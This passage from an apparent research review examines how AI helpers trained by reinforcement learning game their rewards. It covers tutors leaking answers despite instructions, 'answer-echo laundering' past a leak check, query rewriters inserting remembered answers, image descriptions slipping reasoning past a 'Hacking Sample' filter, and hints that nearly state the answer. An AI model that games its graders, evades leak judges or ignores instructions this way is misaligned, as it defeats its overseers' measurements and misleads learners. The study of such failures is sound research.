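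The students trained after reinforcement learning give more direct evidence that the full reward remained useful through the 125 updates of training, which covered less than one pass through the problems. They averaged 49.50, compared with roughly 46 for the best of the 16 earlier datasets, if the 90% refers to the same three tests. Longer training might still produce explanations that earn a high reward but teach little.

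### A tutor that holds a conversation

The ETH tutor has to help through conversation, so it can give the answer away gradually. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to tutor an 8-billion-parameter Llama model prompted to act as a student. The tutor doesn't receive the solutions, but on its own it solves 66% of the problems, compared with 25% for the student. The researchers instructed it in its prompt never to reveal the answer.

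A conversation lasts up to 16 turns. In half of the training conversations the student starts by showing an attempt, and in the rest the tutor speaks first. Afterwards, the student tries to solve the problem eight times with the conversation in its prompt, and the share of correct attempts is r_sol. Another language model then judges the conversation. One set of instructions asks whether the tutor gave away too much, and another asks whether its messages were short, natural and left most of the talking to the student. The judge answers each twice. If all four verdicts are favorable, r_ped is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The reward is

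$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + (r_{\text{ped}} - 1)\lambda$$

so a conversation that the judge rejects loses λ. (This λ is unrelated to the one in Sakana's reward.) Smaller rewards and penalties cover matters of format, such as ending the conversation properly.

Suppose the student solves the problem 98% of the time after the tutor states the answer, and 50% of the time after a series of good questions. With λ = 0, stating the answer earns 0.98 and the questions earn 0.5. The questions earn more once λ exceeds 0.48, if the judge notices the leak. When λ is above 1, a conversation that the judge rejects can't earn more than one it accepts, apart from the small format rewards, because the solve rate can't exceed 1.

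A tutor trained against one judge may learn to exploit that judge's mistakes. For the final evaluation, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues therefore used a judge from a different model family to count leaks on 500 held-out problems. The gain is the student's solve rate after the conversation minus its solve rate before, in percentage points. The last column gives teaching-quality scores from a separate model that was not used in the reward.

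| Tutor | Gain in solve rate | Conversations with a leak | Teaching quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |

Training without a penalty tripled the share of conversations in which the tutor leaked the answer, even though its prompt always included an instruction never to reveal it. This version also produced the largest gain, raising the student's score by 36.2 points, from about 25% to about 61%. The tutor's own score is 66%, so this is roughly what one would expect if the tutor solved the problem and the student copied the result.

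With the penalty set at λ = 0.75, the tutor leaked much less often than the untrained model, and its student gained more than twice as much. A tutor rewarded only for the judge's approval leaked in 3.4% of conversations, but its student gained 7.6 points, fewer than with the untrained tutor.

The results don't change smoothly with λ. Raising it from 0.75 to 1.0 increased leaks from 10.6% to 18.4% and slightly reduced the gain, but raising it again to 1.25 improved both. A difference of almost eight points in the leak rate is too large to come from the choice of 500 test problems, but two training runs with the same λ could easily differ by that much. The table supports the broad pattern that a penalty reduces both leaks and the gain, but it can't show that 0.75 is a better setting than 1.25.

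The tutor still leaks answers at λ = 1 and above, even though a rejected conversation can then hardly ever earn more than an accepted one. The judge used in training may have missed leaks that the evaluation judge caught. Training also lasted only about 300 updates, and may have ended before the tutor stopped leaking answers.

One published conversation illustrates how hard leaks are to judge. In the problem, someone means to square a number on a calculator but presses the square-root key and gets 9. The number was 81, so the correct result is 81², or 6,561. The tutor trained with λ = 0.75 says that the correct answer would have been 81, adds that it isn't giving the answer away, and asks the student for the answer. The student replies with 81, and the tutor praises the student for working this out alone. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present the conversation as an example of good guidance,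 although the student repeats an answer the tutor has just stated, and that answer is wrong. Neither set of instructions for the judge includes a check on whether what the tutor says is true.

### Why solving with the conversation in view is a poor test of learning

The simulated student's weights stay fixed, so it keeps nothing from a conversation except the text in its prompt. When it attempts the same problem with that text in view, the solve rate measures how useful the conversation is as notes for that problem, and the most useful notes contain the answer. The solve rate therefore doesn't measure learning, just as an exam wouldn't if pupils had the teacher's worked solutions to the same questions on their desks.

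*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, changes the test in two ways. First, the student gets a new problem that needs the same method. If the tutor has helped it add up the prime factors of 85,085, for example, the test might ask for the sum of the prime factors of 34,034. Second, the researchers replace everything the tutor said with the word "hidden", so the student sees only its own side of the conversation. They express the gain as a share of the possible improvement. If the student solves a problem 28% of the time before the conversation and 46% of the time after it, it has gained 18 of a possible 72 points, or 0.25.

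On this test, the earlier ETH tutor produced a gain of 0.13, and the untrained model it started from produced a gain of 0.14. The gap is well within the margin of error, so training had no measurable effect on how well the student handled new problems. Macina and colleagues don't give the λ of the tutor they tested, so this result can't be matched to a row of the table. The result still shows that a tutor can improve on the original test without getting better at preparing this student for the next problem.

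Macina and colleagues then used the new test as the reward for training tutors. As they expected, handing over the solution no longer raised the reward, but the tutors kept doing it. When the reward contained only the new test and a discount for long-winded tutoring, a tutor with 4 billion parameters handed over the solution in 61% of conversations. When the researchers also penalized conversations that contained errors or gave away the solution, the share was 31%. The student's gain was almost the same in both cases, at 0.23 and 0.25. Training removes a habit only if the habit lowers the reward, and without the penalty, giving away the solution neither raised nor lowered it. The researchers trained each version only once. Their leak judge was also stricter than the one in the earlier study, so the percentages can't be compared with those in the table.

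Hiding the tutor's words also left a loophole. During development, some tutors told the student the answer and asked the student to repeat it, so the answer remained in the student's own messages. Macina and colleagues call this "answer-echo laundering". The tutor in the calculator conversation did much the same, although this was unnecessary under the earlier reward. The old answer is of little use on a new problem, but getting the student to repeat the method may be enough to raise the score.

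A test on one new problem also can't reward help whose benefits appear later. Good teachers gradually withdraw their support and give pupils more to do alone. In the largest of the new tutors, with 27 billion parameters, requests for independent work disappeared during training. Macina and colleagues attribute this to the test coming at the end of a single conversation, before such requests can bring any benefit.

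### Simulated students and real ones

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that their tutor was trained with a single student model, that no real pupils took part, and that a proper measure of learning would be a delayed test on new problems. Their work also covers only mathematics. With only one student model, it is unclear whether the tutor would suit learners who make different mistakes. The lack of real pupils is a more basic problem, because a language model has no memory of the lesson that could fade, and it doesn't get bored or stop trying when someone else does the work.

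*StudentSim* (2026) similarly argues that when a language model is told to play a student, the reward it provides is only as reliable as its imitation. It proposes training the simulated student on records of real learners. Macina and colleagues instead avoided, as far as possible, telling the model to act like a student, so that its errors would be its own real mistakes. Those mistakes may still differ from the ones children make.

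*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) classified 88 studies of AI tutors and found that ten measured human learning. Only one of those ten tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Many of the other studies did not set out to measure learning, so they should not be counted as failed attempts. Delayed tests are feasible even on a large scale. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes an experiment in which more than 6,000 middle-school students took a test one week later on material they had practiced and material they had not.

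*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* found the same gap between performance with help and ability without it in an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students. Both of the tutors it tested used OpenAI's GPT-4, and neither had been trained on students' scores. One was an ordinary chatbot, and the other had prompts designed to protect learning. During practice, the chatbot improved students' performance by 48% and the other tutor by 127%. After the researchers took the tools away, students who had used the chatbot did 17% worse than students who had never had access to either. The other tutor's safeguards largely prevented this harm. Ranking by practice scores would therefore put the two tutors in the right order, but it would also put the chatbot above no AI at all, even though students learned less with it.

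## Query rewriters and image describers that insert the answer

Sakana AI's teacher had the solution in its prompt. Most helpers don't, but a language model can often recall an answer or work it out, as the ETH tutor did, and then pass it on. Models that rewrite questions as search queries and models that describe images for a solver provide clear examples of this.

### Search queries that contain the answer

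In *DeepRetrieval*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a helper, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, to rewrite questions as queries for a search engine, which takes the solver's place. For factual questions, the search engine used BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It searched 21 million short passages from Wikipedia, and the helper's reward depended on the rank of the first passage that contained an accepted answer.

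| Rank of the first passage with an answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 5.0 |
| 6 to 20 | 4.0 |
| 21 to 50 | 2.0 |
| 51 to 100 | 1.0 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 1,001 to 3,000 | 0.1 |
| Below 3,000 | −3.5 |

One of the questions is "who did the music for the new blade runner film", and the accepted answers are Hans Zimmer and Benjamin Wallfisch. A helper could improve the query by adding "composer" and "soundtrack", but adding "Hans Zimmer" would probably work better. The name is rare, so BM25 ranks passages that contain it higher. Any of those passages earns the reward, even one about Zimmer's music for a different film, because the grader only checks whether the passage contains an accepted answer.

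Jiang and colleagues call this knowledge injection. To measure it, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet search the queries for words that matched an accepted answer and that the helper could not have taken from the question. Claude also wrote a cleaned version of each such query without those words, and the researchers compared the search results for the two versions. The table shows how often the top five passages included an accepted answer. Natural Questions contains questions from real users, TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and SQuAD contains questions about particular Wikipedia passages.

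| Dataset | Original question | Trained helper's query | Queries with an inserted answer | Results after removing the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 43.8% | 57.5% | 22.1% or 33.4% | Still fairly strong |
| TriviaQA | 66.3% | 73.2% | 41.5% or 56.9% | Much worse |
| SQuAD | 57.4% | 59.4% | 4.6% or 10.5% | Almost unchanged |

The paper gives two injection rates for each dataset, a lower one in the main text and a higher one in the appendix, and does not explain the difference. Both sets of rates rank the datasets in the same order. Some insertion is normal. *Can Synthetic Query Rewrites Capture User Intent Better than Humans* (2025) measured the share of names and other entities in rewritten queries that came from the reference documents and answers, and found that it was about 6% even when people did the rewriting.

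Inserted answers produced most of the improvement on TriviaQA, but most of the insertions were unnecessary. The success rate rose by 6.9 points, while at least 41.5% of queries contained an inserted answer. Even if the insertions produced the whole gain, the net number of failed searches they turned into successful ones was only about one for every six insertions.

The differences between datasets probably reflect which questions the helper can answer from memory. A small model may well answer common trivia correctly, but it is unlikely to answer a typical SQuAD question, such as who led the Denver Broncos with 105 receptions. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often inserted answers on SQuAD too, but this had little effect on the results. The trained helper rarely did, which suggests that training had taught it to insert answers for some kinds of questions and not others.

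Under this reward, guessing can raise the average reward even when most guesses are wrong. Suppose a plain query puts the first passage with the answer at rank 30, for a reward of 2. A correct guess moves the passage into the top five, for a reward of 5, and a wrong guess pushes it down to rank 80, for a reward of 1. If a guess is right with probability p, the average reward is 5p + (1 − p), which is more than 2 when p is above 25%. If the plain query already puts the passage in the top five, a guess can't raise the reward.

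One published query may show a trained helper trying to insert the answer without having the correct one. The question asked for another term for a pivot mounting, and the answer was "trunnion". The helper wrote "The alternative term for the pivot mounting, which is the pivot mounting", repeating the question's own words where the answer would go.

### When the helper doesn't know

Inserting a correct answer can help the user. Someone who wants to know who wrote the film's music may get a passage that confirms the name, and has no reason to mind that the helper supplied it first. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025) compared three ways of rewriting queries and found that turning the query into an answer improved results for more search models than either of the other two.

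The higher success rate is misleading as evidence of better searching because it also measures the helper's memory. If the question is who wrote the music for the new Blade Runner film, a helper whose knowledge predates that film might insert Vangelis, who wrote the music for the original. The search engine would then rank passages about the original film higher, and these could lead a reader to accept the wrong answer. For a question about a company's internal documents, the helper may have no remembered answer to insert.

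Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, looked for this weakness in ordinary language models that had no training on search results. One of the methods they tested, Query2doc, asks a model to write a passage that answers the query and then searches for the passage and the query together. The task was to find evidence for or against factual claims. The researchers divided the claims according to whether the generated passage contained a sentence that followed from the reference evidence. With GPT-4o mini as the writer, the top five results contained this share of the evidence:

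| Claims | FEVER (Wikipedia) | SciFact (research abstracts) |
|---|---|---|
| All, searching with the claim alone | 31.0% | 51.2% |
| All, with a generated passage | 36.4% | 55.1% |
| Generated passage contained the evidence | 40.5% | 63.3% |
| Generated passage did not | 23.8% | 45.9% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the method helps, on average, only when the model already knows the evidence. The table supports this less firmly than it seems to. The figures of 31.0% and 51.2% are averages over all claims, and claims about obscure facts may be harder to search for whatever the query. To show that the generated passages did harm, one would have to compare the results with those of the plain search on the same obscure claims. Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) state a similar limit in the title of their paper, *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*.

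Rewriting can also help when the model can't have seen the documents in training and so can't be answering from memory. *Better Together* (2026) tested combinations of rewriting methods on synthetic company documents released in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. The gains were larger on these documents than on the paper's other datasets.

The largest gain in DeepRetrieval also has little to do with inserted answers, because it came from a separate task with no short answer to insert. The helper wrote queries for PubMed, a database of medical research, to find the studies cited in reviews of a given topic. Training raised the share it found from 6.6% to 65.1%. For a question about the drug desmopressin, the helper added the drug's other name, DDAVP, and restricted the search to randomized trials, which also takes knowledge, but of the kind a medical librarian uses.

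### Descriptions that earn the reward without the picture

An image describer can earn a reward when a solver answers correctly from its description. Suppose a bar chart shows that a bakery sold 40 loaves on Monday, 55 on Tuesday, 35 on Wednesday, 60 on Thursday and 75 on Friday. The question is "On how many days did the bakery sell more than 50 loaves?" All four of these invented descriptions lead a competent solver to the right answer, 3, so all four earn the full reward.

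| Description | Kind | Friday's sales according to the description |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 40, Tuesday 55, Wednesday 35, Thursday 60, Friday 75. | Faithful | 75 |
| The bars for Tuesday, Thursday and Friday are above the 50 line. | Selective | More than 50 |
| Three bars stand out from the others. | Answer in disguise | Not given |
| Monday 80, Tuesday 70, Wednesday 60, Thursday 20, Friday 10. | Invented figures | 10 |

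The selective description is true, but the helper has already compared the bars with 50, so the solver only has to count three names. The third description reads like an observation about the picture but contains little except the answer. Every figure in the last description is wrong. A helper could have written it after working out the answer, or by misreading the chart and getting lucky.

Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing with You*, try to prevent such shortcuts by checking each description for the answer. They train one model in two roles. As the Observer, it sees the image and the question and writes a description. As the Solver, it answers using the description. The Observer's reward is

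$$r^O = (1 - I_{\text{leak}})\,\frac{1}{8}\sum_{g=1}^{8} V(\hat a_g, a)$$

where V is 1 if the Solver's answer â_g matches the correct answer a and 0 if it doesn't. The leakage indicator I_leak is 1 if a separate model judges that the description gives away the answer. A description with a detected leak therefore earns nothing, however often the Solver succeeds.

The leak checker receives the question and the description but not the image. It might catch "Three bars stand out from the others", but it can't detect that the invented figures are false.

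To test the checker, Miao and colleagues trained a version without it. Across eight sets of questions about images, average accuracy rose from 42.45% before training to 48.68% after training without the checker and 49.63% after training with it. Most of that 0.95-point difference came from one mathematics test, WeMath, where the score was 50.29% with the checker and 44.19% without it. On the other seven tests, the average difference was only 0.2 points. These figures measure final accuracy, so they don't show how often the descriptions gave away the answer without the checker.

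The researchers also had GPT-5.5 rate 800 descriptions, four for each of 200 training questions, while viewing the images. Within a question, the ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the rewards, and both ranked pairs of descriptions in the same order 73.5% of the time. The reward therefore partly reflects quality, but it ranks many pairs in the wrong order.

One reason may be that the Solver doesn't always need the description. For the first 40 of 200 training steps, it works without the image, because otherwise it tends to ignore the description. After that it receives both, so a poor description can earn a reward when the Solver reads the chart itself.

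### A filter and a run that went wrong

Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Visionary-R1*, have a single model write a description, then its reasoning, then an answer. The reward is

$$R = r_a + r_f + 0.1\,r_c$$

where r_a rewards a correct final answer and r_f the right format. For r_c, the language part of the same model tries to answer the question from the description alone. Its instructions include a filter. If the description contains answers, explanations or reasoning, it must reply "Hacking Sample", which doesn't match the correct answer and so earns nothing.

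The reward for descriptions, r_c, can work as intended. One question showed a stem-and-leaf plot, which lists numbers by their first and last digits, and asked how many shipments had exactly 56 boxes. A model trained to write descriptions, but without r_c, only explained how such a plot works. The model trained with r_c listed all eleven values correctly. r_c raised the score from 62.6% to 64.6% on one set of mathematics questions and from 20.9% to 22.7% on another.

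Xia and colleagues didn't test the reward without the filter, but one of their runs shows the behavior the filter is meant to stop. With a weak, constant KL penalty, the model put a short chain of reasoning where the description belonged and left the reasoning section empty. It scored 60.7% on the first set of questions, slightly below the untrained model's 61.5%. This difference doesn't show how much the shortcut itself hurt the score, because a run with a stronger constant penalty scored about the same after its output had turned into meaningless text.

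A filter might not be enough, because failing it lowers the reward by at most 0.1, while a correct final answer earns 1. If reasoning in the description makes the final answer even slightly more likely to be right, the model may earn more reward overall by including it. In *Seeing with You*, the Observer loses its entire reward when a leak is detected. The question rewriter ReQueR also has a penalty for leaks.

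### Does solving the task count as hacking?

Researchers disagree about how to describe a helper that solves the task itself. Miao and colleagues treat an answer in the description as a failure, and Xia and colleagues use the word "hacking" in their filter. Jiang and colleagues warn that knowledge injection may artificially inflate search results, but they also praise their helper for learning how much knowledge to inject for each dataset.

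Much of this disagreement is about what the goal is. If only the joint score matters, a helper that solves the task is an expensive solver, since the developer also pays for a second model to copy the result. Work on Caddie, a trained adviser, includes the same warning about short tasks. The experiment without a leak checker fits the view that only the joint score matters, because the model kept 6.2 of its 7.2 points of improvement.

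The same behavior is a failure if people will use the description for anything else. A blind reader who asks about the bakery chart may next ask about Friday, and only the faithful description gives the right figure. Even a selective description can be a problem. In one of Miao and colleagues' examples, the question asks which model in a table has the highest recognition score, and the Observer copies out only the recognition column. They present this as a strength, and for that question it is, but a reader with only the description couldn't find out that a different model has the highest total score.

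*WRITEBACK-RAG* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible way to distinguish useful rewriting from inserted answers, which is to check whether the text helps with questions it wasn't written for. The system adds new documents to the collection that a model searches before answering. It uses training questions with known answers to find cases where searching helped, and tries to identify the passages responsible. A language model then merges those passages into a short document. The system involves no reinforcement learning, but it uses the known answers to choose which passages go in. The new documents improved results in all 48 combinations of datasets, models and search methods tested, by 2.14 points on average.

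The paper gives three arguments that the documents don't insert answers. First, the language model that writes them sees the question but never the known answer, so anything it takes from the passages was already in the collection. Second, a document that suited only one training question would not rank highly for different test questions. Third, documents made with one search method helped another method just as much.

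The first reason rules out direct copying of the known answers, but a document could still be built around the answer, because the system selects passages that led to it and the writing instructions ask the model to reuse important terms from the question. The second reason is the strongest. It gives these documents a better defense than a search query or image description has, since those are written for the same question that determines their score. But it depends on how much the test questions differ from the training questions. If a test question closely paraphrases a training question, the document written for the training question will rank highly for both. The third reason shows little, since a plainly stated answer would help any method that reads the document.

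The published examples also show a problem with accuracy. In a document about cadmium chloride, the language model included a sentence about crystals that dissolve in water or ethanol. In the original passage, that sentence described a different compound, cadmium tetrafluoroborate. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can enter the collection and affect later answers.

Another training question was how many episodes the second season of the television series *Big Little Lies* has. The known answer is seven. The published part of the new document gives seven as the number for the first season and doesn't give one for the second. A solver that answered with the first season's number would still get full marks.

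## Hints and practice problems that do not improve the solver

Developers use some helpers only while training the solver, then discard them. The aim is to improve what the solver can do alone afterwards. A hint writer or problem writer of this kind usually works with a solver that is still changing, whereas most of the helpers described so far worked with a fixed one.

As with Sakana AI's teacher, rewarding the solver's measured improvement would be expensive, so most designers have used quicker measures.

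### Hints for questions the solver always fails

GRPO learns nothing from a question if every attempt at it earns the same reward. Suppose a solver makes G attempts and each succeeds with probability p. All of them succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a mixed group is

$$s(p;G) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If a solver answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both right and wrong answers is 99% at p = 0.5 but only 8% at p = 0.01. A hint can raise p on a hard question until such mixed groups become common. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) had the solver write hints for itself from the reference solution. When they tested three solvers without hints, the average scores were 1.2 to 2.0 points higher than after plain GRPO.

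Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026; not the team behind Visionary-R1), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate helper model to write the hints. Their method, HiLL, is used when the solver fails all eight attempts at a question. The helper receives the question, one of the failed attempts and the reference solution, and writes four hints. The solver makes eight new attempts with each. Hints that leak the answer or a key calculation get a reward of −0.2. For other hints, the first part of the reward is s(p_h; 8), where p_h is the solver's success rate with the hint. The solver then trains on its attempts with the best hint, which stays in its prompt, and the helper trains on the rewards for all four hints.

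This reward discourages leaking the solution more than a plain success rate would. If a hint lets the solver succeed every time, the group no longer contains both successes and failures, and the hint earns nothing. But a hint that gives away most of the solution can still earn 0.99 if the solver makes enough mistakes to fail half the time. The solver then practices finishing solutions that the helper started, which may not teach it to start one.

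### What hint reliance measures

To discourage such hints, HiLL multiplies the first part of the reward by a weight that shrinks as the solver's correct solutions come to depend on the hint. For a solution τ to question q, written with hint h, the hint reliance is

$$\rho(\tau) = \log \pi(\tau \mid q, h) - \log \pi(\tau \mid q)$$

where π is the solver's probability of writing the solution. If the hint makes a solution 50 times as probable, its reliance is ln 50, or about 3.9.

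Average reliance has a simple connection to success rates. The probability of writing a particular correct solution is the probability of succeeding at all, times that solution's share of the successes. With the hint this is p_h · P_h(τ | correct), and without it p · P(τ | correct). Taking the logarithm of the ratio and averaging over the correct solutions that the solver writes with the hint gives

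$$\bar\rho = \log\frac{p_h}{p} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_h(\cdot \mid \text{correct}) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid \text{correct})\big)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the average reliance is at least log(p_h/p). Rearranging gives the bound

$$p \ge p_h\, e^{-\bar\rho}$$

Suppose the solver succeeds 1% of the time alone and 50% of the time with a hint. The reliance must then be at least 3.9, whether the hint states the answer or suggests a good method. Only the KL term can distinguish these two kinds of hint, because it measures how much the hint changes which correct solutions the solver writes. A hint with zero reliance can't raise the success rate, because the bound then requires the rate without the hint (p) to be at least the rate with it (p_h).

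Xia and colleagues interpret lower reliance as a stronger guarantee that success with the hint will transfer to the solver working alone. But p in the bound is the solver's current success rate, before it has trained on the hinted solutions. Low reliance therefore guarantees that the solver can already solve the question almost as often without the hint as with it. The bound doesn't show whether training on the hinted solutions will improve the solver.

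The reward also uses a different quantity from the one in the bound. HiLL divides each solution's reliance by its length in tokens, and the weight is exp(−ρ̂/0.3), where ρ̂ is this per-token average, with negative values counted as zero. In a 1,000-token solution, a total reliance of 3.9 becomes 0.0039 per token, which lowers the reward by little more than 1%. If 0.0039 were used in the bound, the solver's success rate without hints would appear to be at least 49.8%, when the true rate in the example is 1%.

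Dividing by length can also hide one decisive step among hundreds of ordinary tokens, which is why Sakana AI's penalty included a maximum. The per-token figure is sensitive to phrasing. When the prompt introduced the hint with "Here is a hint to help you:", the solver tended to write phrases such as "Given the hint", which raised its measured reliance on the hint without changing the mathematics. Xia and colleagues therefore left the introduction out.

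### Results with and without the weight

The evidence for the weight therefore comes mainly from experiments. Xia and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama solver and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen solver, and tested both without hints. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests and on two tests of broader knowledge and reasoning.

| Training | Llama, mathematics | Llama, other | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, other |
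|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 22.5 | 37.8 | 46.7 |
| Plain GRPO | 21.9 | 33.1 | 41.1 | 47.4 |
| Hints, no reliance weight | 23.7 | 34.5 | 42.7 | 49.2 |
| Hints with the weight | 24.6 | 35.3 | 44.2 | 51.0 |

Without the weight, hint reliance rose steadily during training, so the helper earned part of its reward from hints that the solver increasingly depended on. The solvers still finished 1.8 and 1.6 points ahead of plain GRPO in mathematics, so the chance of a mixed group was a useful proxy despite this flaw. Adding the weight raised the scores by another 0.9 and 1.5 points.

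These gains are somewhat uncertain. Xia and colleagues saved each solver every 50 steps and reported the most accurate version, which slightly inflates the scores. HiLL also took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long per step as plain GRPO, so its lead might be smaller if both had the same computing time.

The weight also made hints shorter, with fewer formulas. Xia and colleagues describe these hints as more conceptual, but one of the two pairs they published illustrates this poorly. The problem is to find the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. The helper trained without the weight suggested drawing a line that makes a triangle with sides of 10, 12 and 14, then using the law of cosines. The solver succeeded in half its attempts with this hint. The helper trained with the weight wrote only that the diagonal "emerges from a triangle" with those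 three lengths and that the result is "just above 25".

The diagonal is exactly 25. The shorter hint almost gives away the answer and explains little of the method, yet it evidently passed the check for leaks. Only 13% of the solver's attempts with this hint succeeded, perhaps because "just above 25" led some of them away from 25.

### Imitating a model that has seen the solution

A reference solution can also distort training when no helper writes a hint. In privileged self-distillation, the same model is both student and teacher. The student attempts a question. The teacher has the reference solution in its prompt and predicts each next token of the student's attempt. Training then moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. This gives feedback on every token, whereas GRPO gives only one reward for the whole attempt.

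*Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin et al., 2026) found that the student's accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 training steps and then declined. Over 100 steps, the student referred more and more often to information it didn't have. In one published problem, it had to decide whether a sample mean was within $1 of the population mean. After reaching a conclusion, it wrote that the "reference solution" gave the opposite answer, though its prompt contained no such solution, and started checking its work again.

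Part of their explanation is a limit on how well the student can imitate the teacher. Suppose a question has two equally common solutions, one that begins with algebra and one that begins with a diagram. The teacher is shown one of them and gives that solution's opening a probability of 90%. The student isn't shown either, so its best prediction is 50% for each opening. Its KL divergence from the teacher is then 0.37 nats, the lowest average any student could get.

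In general, this minimum equals the mutual information between the next token and the hidden solution, meaning how much knowing the solution would help to predict the token. Yang and colleagues prove that the total loss is the loss of an ideal imitation task plus this fixed amount:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}^{*} + I(Y_t; R \mid X, Y_{<t})$$

Here X is the question, Y_t is the next token, Y_{<t} is the sequence of tokens before it, and R is the reference solution. The student can reduce only the first term.

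Once the student is close to this minimum, its updates cancel out on average, but each one still pushes it towards the solution stored with that update's question. Yang and colleagues argue that these pushes accumulate until the student is guessing at hidden solutions from the questions alone. They prove that the minimum exists, but not that the pushes accumulate like this. In an experiment where a separate teacher was given only what the student was given, the divergence kept falling, which is evidence that the hidden solution is to blame. A simpler cause may also contribute. A teacher with a reference solution in its prompt will sometimes mention it, and the student learns to imitate that.

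In the proposed remedy, the correctness of the final answer determines whether an attempt becomes more or less likely, and the teacher determines only how much to adjust each token. With this change, accuracy continued to improve past the point where it declined under ordinary self-distillation.

### Problems written to be hard

Even a problem writer that leaks nothing can fail to improve the solver, because a problem can be hard for reasons unrelated to learning. Designers often reward problems that the solver sometimes gets right, because they expect it to learn most from problems at the edge of its ability.

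Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, have one model write programming puzzles and solve them. In one type, the model writes a program and an input, a computer runs the program, and the model then tries to predict the output. If the average success rate is r̄, the reward for writing the puzzle is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

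The learnability reward favors the hardest puzzles that the solver ever gets right, although it is described as favoring moderate difficulty. If the solver attempts each puzzle eight times, a puzzle it solves once earns 0.875 and a puzzle it solves four times earns 0.5.

Running the program guarantees a correct answer but not a useful puzzle. For example, a program might scramble a long number and print whether the result is odd or even. A solver that can't follow the scrambling has to guess and will be right about half the time, so the puzzle keeps earning about 0.5 although the solver learns nothing from it. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues more generally that a problem writer with enough freedom has a "dominant strategy" of writing questions that the solver gets right at the ideal rate no matter what the solver does.

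One 7-billion-parameter model still raised its average math score by 10.9 points by training only on coding puzzles it had written itself.

### Questions without known answers

Ordinary mathematics questions have no program to run, so a newly written question comes without a reliable answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, take the answer from the solver itself. The solver attempts each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label, meaning the answer that later training treats as correct. If p̂ is the share of attempts that gave this answer, the problem writer's reward is

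$$r_{\text{uncertainty}} = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half of the attempts agree. The invented questions below show why that can happen.

| Question | The solver's ten answers | Label | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear but hard; the answer is 12 | 12 five times, five different wrong answers | 12, correct | 1 |
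| "A rectangle measures 6 by 8. How big is it?" | 48 five times, 28 four times, 10 once | 48, one of several readings | 1 |
| Contains a tempting mistake; the answer is 12 | 15 five times, 12 three times, two others | 15, wrong | 1 |
| Easy; the answer is 12 | 12 ten times | 12, correct | 0 |

In the second case, the solver has calculated the area, the perimeter and the diagonal correctly, and its answers differ only because the question is unclear. In the third case, training on the label would penalize the solver for its three correct answers.

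Huang and colleagues keep only questions on which three to seven of the ten attempts agree. This filter removes questions that produce ten different answers, many of which make no sense, but it would keep all three of the questions with full reward.

The writer and the solver take turns training. The table shows how a solver with 4 billion parameters performed over four rounds. GPT-4o and Gemini each checked the labels on a different sample of questions.

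| Round | Solver's mathematics score | Labels correct, checked by GPT-4o | Labels correct, checked by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.58 | | |
| 1 | 48.06 | 79% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 69% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.07 | 63% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.52 | not checked | 42.2% |

The questions became harder. A solver saved after the first round matched GPT-4o's answers on 59% of the first round's questions and 47% of the third round's. Some of this drop may come from ambiguous questions, since two models can also disagree when a question has no single answer.

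Most of the improvement came in the first round, when the labels were most accurate. Training the problem writer still helped, since practice on an untrained writer's questions brought the solver's score to only 45.01.

Wrong labels are a plausible cause of the score's fall in the fourth round, though Huang and colleagues doubt that they are the main one. They point out that their smallest solver, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked in the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the largest was still improving when 48.8% were correct. But the smallest solver's score fell by only 0.24 points in the second round, which could easily be chance. The two smaller solvers' scores first fell by more than two points in the third round, when 51% and 52% of their labels were correct, and the largest solver's did so in the fourth, when 42% were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that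 a model trained only on its own output gradually loses variety, which is also plausible.

### Rewarding measured improvement

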